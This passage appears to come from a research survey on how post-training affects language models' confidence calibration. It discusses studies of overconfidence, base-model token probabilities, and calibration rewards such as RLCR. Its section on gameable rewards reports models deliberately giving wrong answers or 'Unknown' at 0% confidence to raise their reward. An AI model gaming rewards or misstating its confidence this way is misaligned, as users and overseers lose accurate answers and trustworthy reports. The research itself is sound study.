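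*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared the base and post-trained versions of six open models on multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects. Its main measure, expected calibration error, groups answers by confidence and averages the gap between each group's confidence and its accuracy. When confidence was measured by token probabilities, the average error rose from about 6 percentage points in the base models to 22 in the post-trained models, even though accuracy improved. The error rose from 6 to 11 points for the larger Llama model and from 6 to 42 for the smaller Gemma model. Most of the increase remained when the researchers removed the formatting that marks user and assistant turns.

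Stated percentages also got worse after post-training, but they were already poor. When the researchers asked the models how confident they were in each of the four options, including the three wrong ones, the average calibration error was 39 points for the base models and 61 for the post-trained ones. Much of the error in a stated probability can therefore exist before post-training rewards have any effect.

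The post-trained models' confidence also depended on who seemed to have given the answer. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed a model the same answer either as its own earlier reply or as part of the user's message, then asked how likely it was to be correct. On average, models stated percentages 18 points higher when the answer appeared to be their own. The gap was 27 points when models chose from a scale running from "very low" to "very high", and 16 points when confidence was measured by the token probability of "true". GPT-5.2 showed the same pattern, with gaps of 8 to 22 points.

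The researchers presented each of the four options in turn as the model's own answer. Only one option could be correct, yet the average total confidence across the four was between 198% and 315%, depending on the method. When the options came from the user, the total was between 135% and 243%. Having chosen an answer over the alternatives can be a reasonable ground for trusting it more, but the options presented as the model's own included ones it would not have chosen. The error may be in the models' beliefs, if they treat having given an answer as evidence for it, or in their reports, if they have learned to stand by whatever they appear to have said.

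Different kinds of post-training have different effects. Li, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model in three ways on the same collection of maths problems:

- **Supervised training.** The model learned to reproduce correct worked solutions from a larger model.
- **Reinforcement learning.** The model wrote its own solutions and earned a reward when the final answer was correct.
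- **Distillation.** The model wrote its own solutions and learned to match the larger model's token probabilities at each step.

Confidence was measured by how concentrated the model's next-token probabilities were. The first test was whether confidence before any reasoning could predict which problems the model would solve. If confidence carried no information, a solved problem would have higher confidence than an unsolved one 50% of the time. The actual figure was 59% for the starting model, 64% after distillation, 53% after supervised training and 32% after reinforcement learning. After reinforcement learning, then, the model tended to start out more confident on the problems it went on to fail.

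The models ranked differently once the reasoning was complete. A majority vote among the most confident tenth of the reinforcement-learning model's solutions was right 62.8% of the time, compared with 57.4% for a vote among all of them. The same selection reduced accuracy by about five percentage points for each of the other two models. So reinforcement learning had not simply made confidence less informative, and a correction fitted at one stage of an answer might fail at another. These results cover one fairly small model and concern token probabilities, not stated ones.

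### A robot experiment with known probabilities

Researchers testing a model on exam questions can measure how often its answers are right, but they don't know what probability it should have given to any one answer. *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by using a simulation whose probabilities can be calculated exactly.

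In the simulation, a robot arm pushes a small cube towards a goal, past an object that should not be touched. There are 12 possible outcomes, defined by where the cube ends up, whether anything touches the protected object and whether the cube drops. The result depends on friction, a delay in the controls and a small error in the stated position, none of which the language model can see. These hidden factors have 80 equally likely combinations. The simulation ran all 80 for every layout and push, so an outcome that occurred in 20 of them had a probability of exactly 25%.

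Shi and colleagues first trained a 1.5-billion-parameter language model to predict these probabilities from written descriptions. On new layouts, its predicted probability of a hazard (a drop or a contact) was off by 2.4 percentage points on average. They then trained it further on comparisons between two candidate outcomes. For each comparison, they drew an actual outcome, and an automatic judge picked the candidate closer to it, without error.

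The training used the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way to turn comparisons into scores. It assumes that the chance of one outcome beating another is its share of their combined probability. For a winner $w$ and a loser $l$, the loss is

$$-\log\frac{p_w}{p_w+p_l}.$$

Developers commonly train reward models with the same formula, using exponentials of the scores in place of probabilities.

The method goes wrong because an outcome can win a comparison by being close to what happened, even if it never happens itself. Suppose the cube stops on the left half the time and on the right half the time, but never in the middle. Whichever side it stops on, "middle" is closer than the opposite side. Each of the three outcomes therefore wins half of its comparisons against each of the others, and Bradley–Terry training gives all three a probability of one third, even though every comparison was truthful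 and the cube never stops in the middle.

A method that accounts for the judge's rule avoids this. "Left" beats "middle" only when the cube stops on the left, so winning half of those comparisons means that "left" has a probability of 50%. By the same reasoning, "right" also has a probability of 50%, which leaves 0% for "middle".

In the experiment, Bradley–Terry training moved 33 to 43 percentage points of the model's probability onto outcomes that occurred in none of the 80 runs. Training on the same comparisons with a likelihood that included the judge's rule left at most 1.4 points on such outcomes. More comparisons didn't correct the Bradley–Terry error, because it was part of the optimum. The researchers had calculated before training that this optimum would put 37.9 points on outcomes that never occurred.

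The model still usually identified the most likely outcome, but its probabilities were more spread out than before. The biased reward models had encouraged the opposite, overconfidence. In one case, the model gave a hazard a probability of 36.7% when the true probability was 20%.

Such errors matter when someone applies a decision threshold. Shi and colleagues had chosen a threshold of 23% for the original model, above which the robot would not attempt the push. With the same threshold, the share of pushes wrongly rejected rose from 1.7% to about 13% after Bradley–Terry training. Raising the threshold to 42–46% removed most of the loss, but choosing the new threshold required the true probabilities, which the comparisons were supposed to replace.

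Part of this harm came from how the researchers set up the outcomes. Four of the 12 were physically impossible, such as a cube that fell below the table and ended up on top of it, and all four counted as hazards. When the researchers removed them and retrained the model, about 29 points still moved to outcomes that never occurred, but most of the harm to decisions disappeared.

The experiment covers one task, one small model and one judge, and it left out the usual penalty for moving away from a reference model. The distorted optimum does not depend on the model, so larger models trained the same way would have the same optimum, but nobody has tested whether they would reach it. The result still shows that training on comparisons can distort probabilities even when the judge has no bias towards confidence or caution.

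### Faulty reports and faulty beliefs

Training in the robot experiment made the model's accurate probabilities inaccurate, but the outputs don't show what changed inside the model. The model could still rank situations by risk about as well as before, which is why a new threshold worked. It may have kept an accurate estimate of each risk and learned to convert it into a different output, or the training may have replaced the estimate itself.

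Training can be designed to change the confidence a model states without changing its credences. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) describes a method that samples many answers to a question, estimates confidence from how much they agree, and adds a matching hedge to each answer. The model is then trained on the hedged answers. A model that named the same suspect in six of ten answers before this training should still do so afterwards, but with wording that shows its doubt. Ordinary post-training isn't designed to keep credences fixed, so it could change a model's wording, its credences or both.

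The frontier models that kept guessing despite a nine-point penalty for errors are just as hard to interpret. They may have had credences above 90% in answers that were often wrong, or they may have had lower credences and answered anyway because training had rewarded answering. Their scores improved when they answered each question twice and abstained if the answers differed, which suggests that they had some sign of their uncertainty and had not acted on it. But the second answer may have supplied new evidence instead of revealing existing uncertainty.

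As the recalibration example showed, outcomes alone can't distinguish a shift caused by the reward from overconfidence in the model's beliefs. When stated probabilities are poorly calibrated, the fault could lie in the model's reports, its beliefs, or both, so the developer can't tell whether to change how the model expresses confidence or how it weighs evidence.

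## The view that the pre-trained model's token probabilities hold the belief

If post-training can distort a model's reports, one response is to treat the base model's token probabilities as its credences, and post-training as adding a shift to them. On this view, a researcher can recover the credences by going back to the base model or by removing the shift.

### The case for reading the base model

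Pre-training scores a model's next-token probabilities by log loss. Log loss is a proper scoring rule, so the model gets its best expected score when the probabilities it outputs match its actual forecast of the text. Nobody rates the output for tone, so sounding confident doesn't improve the score.

On multiple-choice questions, predicting the text can also mean predicting which answer is correct. If the training text contains many exam questions followed by answer keys that are nearly always right, the probability that the next token is "B" is almost the same as the probability that B is correct. Base models are often well calibrated on such questions, and post-training tends to make their calibration worse. A natural explanation is that the base model's probabilities were its beliefs, and post-training changed only how the model expresses them.

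### Inner and declared confidence

In *Out of the Black Box*, Chen, Didisheim and Somoza (2026) make a similar distinction within a single post-trained model, GPT-4o. They call its token probabilities "inner" probabilities and treat them as its beliefs. They regard its "declared" confidence, the number it writes when asked, as just more generated text, which depends on the preceding text.

The test used 500 news items about companies. GPT-4o was close to undecided on all of them, with a token probability between 40% and 60% that the news was good for the share price. On each run, the model wrote "A" for positive or "B" for negative, then a confidence between 0 and 1. Over 100 runs, the same item could get an A on some runs and a B on others by chance alone. Declared confidence was on average 0.034 higher after an A than after a B. For items where B was the more likely letter, it was still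 0.022 higher after an A, so the model was not just reporting that A had better support. Declared confidence was also exactly 0.8 in more than 35% of cases.

Token probabilities were more useful than declared confidence for picking out good predictions. GPT-4o classified 100,000 news items. For the 20% of items with the most extreme token probabilities, its classifications matched the direction of the share price that day 64.7% of the time, and for the 20% with the least extreme, about 51%. In a simulated trading strategy, keeping only the predictions with high confidence by token probability raised the Sharpe ratio, a measure of return per unit of risk, from 4.24 to 5.15. Selecting by declared confidence brought no improvement.

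The token probabilities also responded to evidence somewhat as beliefs should. They were slightly more extreme when the prompt said that analysts agreed about a company than when it said that they disagreed. Adding isolated words such as "certainty" or "doubt" made no significant difference.

These results are good evidence for ranking predictions by token probability, but weaker evidence that the probabilities are credences, because GPT-4o was post-trained and post-training can shift token probabilities. The probabilities cluster near 0% and 100%, but even the top fifth of predictions were right less than two thirds of the time. Chen and colleagues accept that the absolute values may be biased and use only the ranking. A researcher who needs the absolute values must remove any shift caused by post-training.

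### Dividing out the reward

When post-training rewards whole answers, the best possible result multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer $y$ by $e^{r(y)/\beta}$ and rescales. A researcher who knows the reward $r$ and the penalty strength $\beta$ can reverse this:

1. List the possible answers and look up the trained model's probability for each.
2. Score each answer with the reward model that the developers used in training.
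3. Divide each probability by $e^{r(y)/\beta}$.
4. Rescale the results so that they add up to one.

Suppose the trained model answers "yes" 86% of the time and "no" 14%. The reward model gives "yes" a score of 1.0 and "no" 0.3, and $\beta$ is 0.5. The reward has then multiplied the odds of "yes" by $e^{0.7/0.5}$, or about four. Dividing the trained model's odds, about 6, by four gives the odds without the reward's effect, about 1.5, or a probability of 60%.

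The calculation assumes that training reached its optimum. If training stopped when the odds had only doubled, the model answers "yes" 75% of the time. Dividing those odds by four then gives 43% instead of the true 60%, which makes "no" the more likely answer.

A small $\beta$ causes a different problem. Gans shows that the trained model then puts nearly all its probability on the answers with the highest reward. An answer that the reference model gave 40% of the time may end up with a probability close to zero, and the division turns a tiny error in that probability into a large one.

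A researcher with access to the reference model can read its probabilities directly instead of calculating them. But the reference model has often already had supervised training on example answers, so its probabilities may differ from the base model's.

### Borrowing the base model's confidence

Two recent methods use the base model itself and need neither the reward nor the correct answers. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces one of them, Disagreement-Aware Confidence Alignment. It adjusts the post-trained model's probabilities with a single number, the temperature $T$. Each option's probability is raised to the power $1/T$, and the results are rescaled to sum to 1. A temperature above 1 lowers the model's confidence. With two options and $T = 2$, for example, a probability of 95% becomes 81%.

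To choose $T$, the method gives both models the same multiple-choice questions and keeps those on which they pick the same option. It then finds the temperature that brings the post-trained model's probabilities closest to the base model's. Including the other questions could distort the fit. If post-training taught the model a correct answer to which the base model gave a low probability, matching the base model would make the post-trained model underconfident.

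In *BaseCal*, Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran this method on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. Calibration error fell from 11 to 5 percentage points for Llama 3.1, from 26 to 7 for Qwen2.5 and from 25 to 6 for Olmo 2. Each model had 7 or 8 billion parameters.

Temperature scaling can correct general overconfidence, but it can't correct every reward shift. Suppose training doubled the weight on "yes" outcomes, so that a model with a credence of 50% states 67%. Any finite temperature would leave the stated probability of "yes" above 50%.

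OpenAI has not released GPT-4o's base model, so Luo and colleagues calibrated GPT-4o with other pre-trained models. They report that the method works regardless of which pre-trained model supplies the confidence. This makes the method more useful but weakens the case that it recovers GPT-4o's beliefs, because another developer's model can't contain GPT-4o's credences. The other model may instead estimate how hard each question is, which is enough to improve calibration.

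Tan and colleagues extended the idea to free-text answers. In the first version of their method, the post-trained model writes an answer. The base model then processes the question and answer, and the average probability it gives to the answer's tokens is the confidence. The table shows the calibration error, in percentage points, before and after this step. The first four datasets have free-text answers.

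| Dataset | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Olmo 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 17 → 3 | 34 → 11 | 21 → 3 |
| Natural Questions | 45 → 25 | 56 → 32 | 44 → 23 |
| WebQuestions | 38 → 19 | 45 → 20 | 36 → 16 |
| SQuAD | 53 → 30 | 60 → 32 | 45 → 21 |
| MMLU | 11 → 4 | 26 → 4 | 25 → 5 |

The second version avoids running the base model for every answer. The researchers gave both models the same text and recorded each model's final-layer activations. They then fitted a linear map that approximates the base model's activations from the post-trained model's. Passing the mapped activations through the base model's output layer gives token probabilities, which the method averages as before. The average error was 19 points, compared with 16 for the first version.

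The map also worked on new kinds of question. When the researchers fitted it on one dataset and used it on another, its error for Llama stayed about the same on average. A temperature fitted to known correct answers did about 9 points worse when they moved it the same way. Tan and colleagues conclude that post-training does not entirely erase the information behind the base model's calibration. This is probably the best evidence for the view, since the map never used correct answers. It shows that the base model's probabilities can be computed from the post-trained model's activations, but not that the post-trained model uses them.

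The remaining errors are a problem for the view. On three of the four free-text datasets, the base model's confidence was still off by 16 to 32 points. Some of this error may come from averaging the token probabilities. Suppose an answer has four tokens, and the base model gives the first a probability of 30% and the other three 100% each, because those three just complete a name. The average is 82.5%, but the base model would produce that answer only 30% of the time.

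### Text probabilities and world probabilities

Log loss trains a base model to forecast text accurately, but someone who asks about a coin wants a forecast of the coin. *What do Language Model Probabilities Represent?* (Wagner and Abend, 2025) illustrates the difference with a biased coin. Suppose the coin lands heads 60% of the time, but writers like to mention heads, so 75% of the sentences that begin "The coin landed on" continue with "heads". A perfect base model gives "heads" a probability of 75%, although the coin's chance of landing heads is 60%.

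A third figure applies if the model has to predict the toss and earns credit only for being right. It should then always answer "heads", which is correct 60% of the time, so the ideal probability of that answer is 100%. Answering "heads" 60% of the time and "tails" 40% would be correct only 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). Base models can show this pattern too, because their training text includes many questions followed by someone's best guess. A change of prompt could move a perfect base model from 75% towards 100% without changing what it had learned about the coin.

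In Chen and colleagues' paper, GPT-4o gave "7" a token probability of 81% when asked for a random number between 1 and 10. They use this to warn against trusting the numbers a model states, but the 81% is itself an inner probability, and it reflects a habit of answering rather than a belief about any event. In their news experiment, the probability of a label may similarly differ from the probability of an event. If a company wins a lawsuit, "positive" is almost certainly the right label for the news, but the chance that the share price rises that day may be much lower.

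Wagner and Abend also cite a finding that language models are biased towards describing bananas as green, presumably because people seldom mention the colour of a yellow one. Suppose 90% of bananas are yellow and 10% are green, and writers are ten times as likely to mention a banana's colour if it is green. Mentions of yellow and green are then in the ratio 0.9 × 1 to 0.1 × 10. A perfect model of this text would complete "The banana is" with "green" rather than "yellow" 53% of the time.

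The arithmetic is the same as for the crash contract, except that writers' interest in green bananas replaces investors' need for money in a crash. These sentences alone can't show whether green bananas are common or just written about more often. Using the base model's probabilities therefore removes the distortion from the developers' reward but leaves an older one from what people choose to write about.

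Defenders of the view could use only questions on which text reports the facts faithfully. Wagner and Abend agree that the two kinds of probability coincide in that case. The results in the table fit this, since the remaining errors are only 4 or 5 points on MMLU, where answer keys are a good guide to the truth. But this limits the method to questions with reliable published answers, and for those a researcher could usually recalibrate in the ordinary way.

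Another response is to have the base model continue a text in which a well-informed forecaster states a probability. The model then predicts what an expert would write about the event. However, this relies on a stated probability, which the view was meant to avoid. That probability may also be inaccurate, since the base models that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested stated percentages that were off by 39 points on average.

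The abstract of the 2026 conference version of *Express Your Doubts* nevertheless calls including probabilities in the output "the only theoretically sound method". That argument is about which kind of output could in principle match the world. A stated probability could, but the argument does not rule out a reward shifting the number.

Someone who knew how often writers mention each outcome could correct for it, just as a developer can divide out a known reward, but for most claims nobody has measured this. The objection therefore seems to defeat the simple version of the view, in which a token probability is the model's credence in the claim the text expresses. A base model may still contain good information about the world, but getting a credence out of it takes an extra step.

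### Whether post-training changes the belief

The view also assumes that post-training doesn't change the model's credences, which is doubtful whenever post-training makes the model more capable. Suppose a base model gives the correct answer to a maths problem a probability of 40%, and post-training then teaches the model to work through such problems reliably. If the trained model's credence is now 90%, the base model's probability no longer matches it. Luo and colleagues' method excludes the questions on which the two models disagree when it fits its temperature, and those are the questions where post-training is most likely to have changed a belief.

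Post-training could also destroy information. Gans proves a result of this kind for predictors of yes-or-no outcomes. He describes a predictor by how it spreads its beliefs across cases. An uninformed predictor gives every case the average probability, while a better-informed one separates likely cases from unlikely ones. Separating them takes resources, such as data or model capacity, so training involves a tradeoff between using fewer resources and reducing the loss.

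How much a predictor gains by separating cases depends on the loss function. Under the Brier score, a predictor with belief $q$ has an expected loss of at least $q(1-q)$. If it gives every case 50%, its expected loss is 0.25. If it correctly divides the cases into two equal groups at 20% and 80%, its expected loss falls to 0.16. The loss falls because the curve $q(1-q)$ bends downwards, and the more sharply such a curve bends, the more the predictor gains.

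By Gans's contraction theorem, if building preferences into the loss flattens this curve, training produces beliefs closer to the average. Suppose neutral training separates the cases into groups at 20% and 80%, while preference-weighted training separates them only into groups at 40% and 60%. These are the beliefs left after dividing out any shift in the reports, and both sets are calibrated.

Stretching 40% and 60% back to 20% and 80% would not recover the probabilities that neutral training would have produced. For the new groups to be calibrated, a third of the cases that neutral training would have put at 80% must now be in the 40% group, and a third of the 20% cases must be in the 60% group. Those cases now have the same output as the rest of their group, so no formula applied to the outputs can separate them.

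His separation theorem shows that, under the same conditions, people who use the predictions do at least as well if the developer trains with a neutral loss and the users apply their own preferences afterwards. Suppose a false alarm does 7 units of harm and a miss does 3, so acting is better when the probability is above 70%. With the neutral predictor, the user acts on the 80% group, and the expected harm is 1.0 per case. With the other predictor, no case reaches 70%, so the user never acts and the expected harm is 1.5 per case.

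Gans's result requires that learning take resources, that the preferences flatten the curve, and that, of any two predictors training might choose, one always be better informed than the other. In the weighted log loss, weights of 1 and ½ flatten the curve, but weights of 2 and 1 make it bend more, even though both pairs shift the reports by the same amount. Gans also shows that building preferences into training can be better when people find detailed probabilities hard to use.

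The theorems concern a predictor's response to a single training objective, whereas post-training starts from a model that already has the information, so they do not prove that post-training destroys what a base model has learned. Gans analyses training on human feedback separately. The linear map in *BaseCal* suggests that much of the information survives in practice, at least for short factual questions.

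### Restoring calibration after reinforcement learning

Further supervised training can repair poor calibration. In *Know When You're Wrong*, Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) started with Qwen3-4B, a model whose last training stage was reinforcement learning, and gave it supervised training on seven benchmarks. They measured confidence by the token probability of the chosen label or, for longer answers, by the probability of "Yes" when they asked the model whether its answer was correct. The average calibration error fell from 16.3 to 3.4 percentage points. More reinforcement learning on the same data reduced it only to 13.5.

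The improvement was large where the original model had been badly overconfident. On one tenth of its TriviaQA answers, its confidence averaged 97.7%, but only 34% of those answers were correct. After supervised training, average confidence was within 9 percentage points of accuracy in every tenth of the answers.

Xie and colleagues describe this as restoring calibration, which suggests that an earlier belief came back, but their training data point to a different explanation. They trained the model on correct labels for classification tasks and, for longer answers, on a mixture of its own right and wrong answers so that it would learn to judge them. All the examples came from the training portions of the same benchmarks. The model could therefore have learned from outcomes how often it tends to be right, much as an outside recalibration would.

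The ranking of answers by confidence also improved, with the chance that a correct answer ranked above an incorrect one rising from 81% to 88%. If supervised training had only undone a uniform exaggeration, the ranking would have stayed the same. The improvement isn't conclusive, because rewards could have shifted confidence by different amounts on different questions and worsened a ranking that was originally better. Comparing the retrained model with Qwen3-4B's base model would help, but the study compared it only with the post-trained model.

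The result is compatible with Gans's theorem, which rules out repairs that use only the predictor's outputs. Xie and colleagues retrained the model with correct answers, which can replace lost information. Their method is therefore good for getting accurate confidence, but it gives little evidence about what the model believed before retraining.

Xie and colleagues argue that supervised training favours calibration because it uses log loss, as pre-training does. But log loss only fits a model to the text it trains on, and different text can change how readily the model answers. In *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models on about 340 short reactions to everyday events, such as a late bus. They trained one version of each model on reactions written as if by someone who believed they were incapable,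 and another on reactions written as if by someone who believed the opposite.

The researchers then asked factual questions. The "incapable" version responded "I don't know" about three to six times as often as the other version, even on questions that both got right when they had to answer. Without that option, the two versions' accuracy differed by at most 2.2 percentage points.

This is only indirectly relevant to credences. Wu and colleagues use "belief" to mean a pattern of responses, and the beliefs they trained are about the self rather than the facts in the questions. The "incapable" models may have had less credence in each answer, or the same credence and a higher threshold for answering. Similar accuracy shows that the models could still pick out the right answers about as often, but it doesn't show how much credence they had in those answers. A separate measure of confidence changed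 according to whether the trained belief was positive or negative, even when the belief was about being lovable. This looks more like a change of tone than a new estimate of the facts.

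## The view that properly scored training makes the stated probability the belief

Developers could change what post-training rewards instead of going back to the base model. If training scores the stated probability with a proper scoring rule, a model gains nothing by exaggerating or hedging. On this view, the reward shift then disappears, and a user can take the stated number as the model's credence. The user only has to ask the model how likely something is, without needing the base model, the reward model or access to activations.

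### Asking for a number

Early support for the view came from models that are now long out of date. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, studied ChatGPT, GPT-4, two versions of Claude and a Llama model, all trained on human feedback. They compared the number a model wrote when asked for its confidence with the probability the model gave to its answer. They estimated that probability by drawing ten answers to each question, because most of the developers did not release token probabilities.

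The stated numbers were usually better calibrated than probabilities measured from repeated answers. On trivia questions, ChatGPT's calibration error was 0.068 with stated numbers and 0.140 with repeated answers. On science questions, asking for a number lowered the error only slightly, from 0.256 to 0.234, but asking for four guesses with a probability for each lowered it to 0.065. Claude 1's stated numbers were worse calibrated than its repeated answers on the science questions.

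This advantage doesn't hold for every model. In the six open models that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested in 2026, stated percentages had much larger errors than token probabilities. Tian and colleagues also changed only the prompts, not the models. The best case for the view comes from newer methods that train the stated number directly.

### Reinforcement Learning with Calibration Rewards

*Beyond Binary Rewards* introduces one such method, Reinforcement Learning with Calibration Rewards (RLCR). The model reasons about a question, writes an answer, discusses its uncertainty, and states a probability $p$ that the answer is correct. Its reward is

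$$z - (p - z)^2,$$

where $z$ is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. The first term rewards correctness, and the second is the Brier loss. If the answer's actual chance of being correct is $c$, the expected reward simplifies to

$$c^2 - (p - c)^2.$$

Suppose a model's answer has a 70% chance of being right. Stating 70% earns 0.49 on average, stating either 50% or 90% earns 0.45, and stating 100% earns 0.40. An answer with a 40% chance of being right earns at most 0.16 on average. The model therefore does best by giving the answer most likely to be correct and stating that answer's true chance of being right.

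The correctness term is essential because, with the Brier loss alone, a deliberately wrong answer given with 0% confidence would earn zero, the highest possible score, while the 70% answer would earn at most −0.21 on average.

Log loss is also proper, but combining it with a reward for correctness can still make a deliberate error score higher than the model's best answer. With a correctness reward of 1 and an accurate stated probability, an answer with a 70% chance of being right scores about 0.09 on average, and one with a 60% chance scores about −0.07. The model would do better to replace the 60% answer with one it is certain is wrong and state 0%, which scores 0. A larger correctness reward lowers the probability below which this happens but never eliminates the problem, because log loss has no upper limit. Brier loss can't exceed 1, so a correctness reward of 1 is enough to prevent it.

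The same reward can also be read as a set of decisions about whether to answer a quiz, with one quiz for every threshold $t$ between 0 and 1. Each quiz gives $2(1-t)$ points for a correct answer, takes away $2t$ for a wrong one and gives nothing for abstaining, so answering raises the expected score only if the chance of being right is above $t$. A model that states 70% is treated as answering every quiz with a threshold below 70% and abstaining from the rest. Its total score over all the quizzes is exactly the RLCR reward. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, prove that every reward scheme of this safe kind is a weighted collection of such quizzes, plus a fixed bonus that is at least as large for correct answers as for wrong ones.

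*Beyond Binary Rewards* tested RLCR on a base model with 7 billion parameters. One version was trained on maths problems and another on HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from several paragraphs, with some of those paragraphs removed. The table compares RLCR with ordinary training that rewards only correct answers, with errors in percentage points.

| Training questions | Test questions | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, RLCR | Calibration error, ordinary | Calibration error, RLCR |
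|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | HotpotQA | 63.0% | 62.1% | 37 | 3 |
| HotpotQA | Six other datasets | 53.9% | 56.2% | 46 | 21 |
| Maths | Maths | 72.9% | 72.7% | 26 | 10 |
| Maths | Five other datasets | 52.5% | 50.9% | 49 | 25 |

Most of the improvement came from the reward rather than the instruction to think about uncertainty. The same instruction lowered the ordinarily trained HotpotQA model's error only from 37 to 34 points. The RLCR model's error was just 9 points even when it was told to skip the discussion of uncertainty.

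RLCR also made the stated probabilities more coherent. When the model gave several incompatible answers to a HotpotQA question on different attempts, the confidence levels it stated for them added up to about 100%. On unfamiliar datasets, the totals exceeded 100%, but by less than after ordinary training.

In *RL-ARC*, a second team, Lee and Lee (2026), found a larger drop in accuracy after training three models on maths problems with RLCR. Compared with ordinary training, accuracy on maths fell by 0.6 percentage points for one Qwen model, 2.0 for another and 7.4 for a Llama model. On other kinds of question, calibration error fell from about 50 points to between 20 and 28. That is a large improvement, but a user who trusted these models' stated probabilities on an unfamiliar subject would still be badly misled.

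### Rewards that a model can game

Tan and colleagues tested whether models learn to give wrong answers when doing so earns a higher reward. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on four datasets with a range of rewards. When the reward used only the Brier or log loss, accuracy fell to almost zero on all four datasets.

If the Brier loss counts double, the expected reward for an accurately stated $c$ is $c(2c-1)$, which is negative below 50%. The model should then give up only on questions it would probably get wrong. On a version of HotpotQA with missing sources, accuracy on easy questions fell from 63% with the ordinary reward to 53%, and accuracy on hard questions fell from 21% to 10%. In some cases the model answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. The same reward cut accuracy to almost zero on one of the two maths datasets but did almost no harm on the other, so the theory is better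 at predicting which rewards are risky than when a model will exploit them.

If a model answers "Unknown" with 0% confidence and the grader marks that answer wrong, the stated confidence is perfectly calibrated and arguably honest. But it doesn't show how much credence the model had in the answer it would otherwise have given. Training with a proper score can therefore produce accurate reports about claims that are of no interest.

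Rewards that can't be gamed in this way can still penalize overstatement and understatement differently. One of Tan and colleagues' schemes gives $p$ for a correct answer and $p + \ln(1-p)$ for a wrong one. It is proper, but for an answer with a 70% chance of being right, overstating by 20 points lowers the average reward by 0.13, while understating by 20 points lowers it by 0.05. Under RLCR, both lower it by 0.04. A model that never reaches the exact optimum may therefore end up on the side with the smaller penalty. In most of the experiments, schemes that punished overstatement more heavily produced less confident models. The exception was one model on one maths dataset, where many badly formatted answers affected the results.

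Lee and Lee's own method shows how a successor to RLCR can improve calibration while bringing a reward shift back. It asks the model for a second number, $r$, its confidence in its reasoning. A correct answer then incurs an extra penalty proportional to $(p-r)^2$, and a wrong one an extra penalty proportional to $r^2$. If both penalties have the same weight $\lambda$, the expected reward is highest at

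$$p = \frac{c}{1 + \lambda c(1-c)}.$$

With $\lambda = 0.5$, reporting about 63% earns the highest expected reward when the chance is 70%. On unfamiliar questions, the method reduced calibration error to 16 to 19 points, compared with 20 to 28 for RLCR. Part of that gain may come from the reward favouring cautious reports, which offsets the models' overconfidence. If so, the stated probabilities would be better forecasts, but the reward would still be shifting them away from the model's own estimates.

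### Models that keep to a few numbers

Reinforcement learning can reward only the confidence values that a model states during training. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* found that three models, before any confidence training, each stated a confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of responses, even though many of their answers were wrong. When the researchers trained one of these models with RLCR, its calibration error fell, but its confidence became no better at separating right answers from wrong ones. The model had mostly shifted between a few high values, which brought its average confidence closer to its average accuracy.

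The paper explains this with a simplified model of training, in which the push towards a number is weaker when the model rarely states it. Suppose an answer has a 40% chance of being right, and the model can state either 90% or 40%. If it states each half the time, training pushes it strongly towards 40%. If it states 40% only once in a hundred attempts, the push is about 25 times weaker, although switching to 40% would increase the reward by the same amount.

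After training, the model's accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard set of maths problems than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower. A model like this could have credences that vary a lot between problems and still state nearly the same probability for all of them.

The paper's remedy is a round of supervised training before the reinforcement learning. For each question, the researchers draw 50 responses and give each one a target confidence halfway between the model's success rate on that question and the response's own correctness. If 30 of the 50 are right, the right ones get a target of 80% and the wrong ones 30%. The training set contains equal numbers of responses for each target value, so the training covers the whole scale. This improved both calibration and the ranking of answers for all five reinforcement learning methods they tried. But the targets depend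 only on which answers were correct, so the method trains the model to state certain probabilities without testing what it believes.

### How people respond to proper scores

A proper score elicits a forecaster's credence only if the forecaster tries to maximise the expected score. Economists have studied this limitation in people for decades, because many people care about risk as well as the average payment.

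Suppose a researcher pays someone a dollar minus their Brier loss to forecast an event, and the person's credence is 80%. Stating 80% pays 96 cents if the event happens and 36 cents if it doesn't. A risk-averse person will state a lower probability, accepting a slightly lower average payment to get more than 36 cents if the event doesn't happen. If their utility is the square root of the payment, their best report is about 74%. Someone with a different credence and a different attitude to risk could also have 74% as their best report, so the researcher again can't work out both the credence and the attitude to risk from the report alone.

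Offerman, Sonnemans and colleagues developed a correction in *A truth serum for non-Bayesians* (2009). The researcher first pays the person to forecast events with known probabilities, such as draws from an urn whose contents are visible. If the person states 74% when the chance is 80%, the researcher can read a later "74%" about an unfamiliar event as a credence of 80%. Unlike ordinary recalibration, this compares reports with probabilities the person presumably believes, not with how events turned out. It assumes that the person treats risk the same way in both parts of the experiment.

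Another approach changes the payment instead of correcting the report. *The Binarized Scoring Rule* (Hossain and Okui, 2013) describes a method in which a better score raises the person's chance of winning a fixed prize. Because the person either wins the prize or doesn't, it makes no difference how much they value a larger payment over a smaller one. Someone with a credence of 80% has an 84% chance of winning if they state 80%, and a lower chance if they state anything else.

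The 2010 working version of Hossain and Okui's *The Binarized Scoring Rule of Belief Elicitation* describes a test in which 153 students in Japan forecast draws from an urn with known contents. Their typical error (the square root of the average squared error) was about 10 percentage points with the prize method and 13 with direct payment. More risk-averse students stated numbers closer to 50% under direct payment, but risk aversion had no clear effect under the prize method. The prize method doesn't help if the person has another stake in the event, the same problem Kadane and Winkler identified.

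Later experiments were less encouraging. In *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022) told participants the chance that a red urn had been selected and asked them to report it under the prize method. In a group told only that honest reports gave the best chance of winning, 21.7% of reports were false. The share was 41.5% in a group that also saw exactly how each report would affect the chance of winning. Many of the false reports were closer to 50% than the true chance was.

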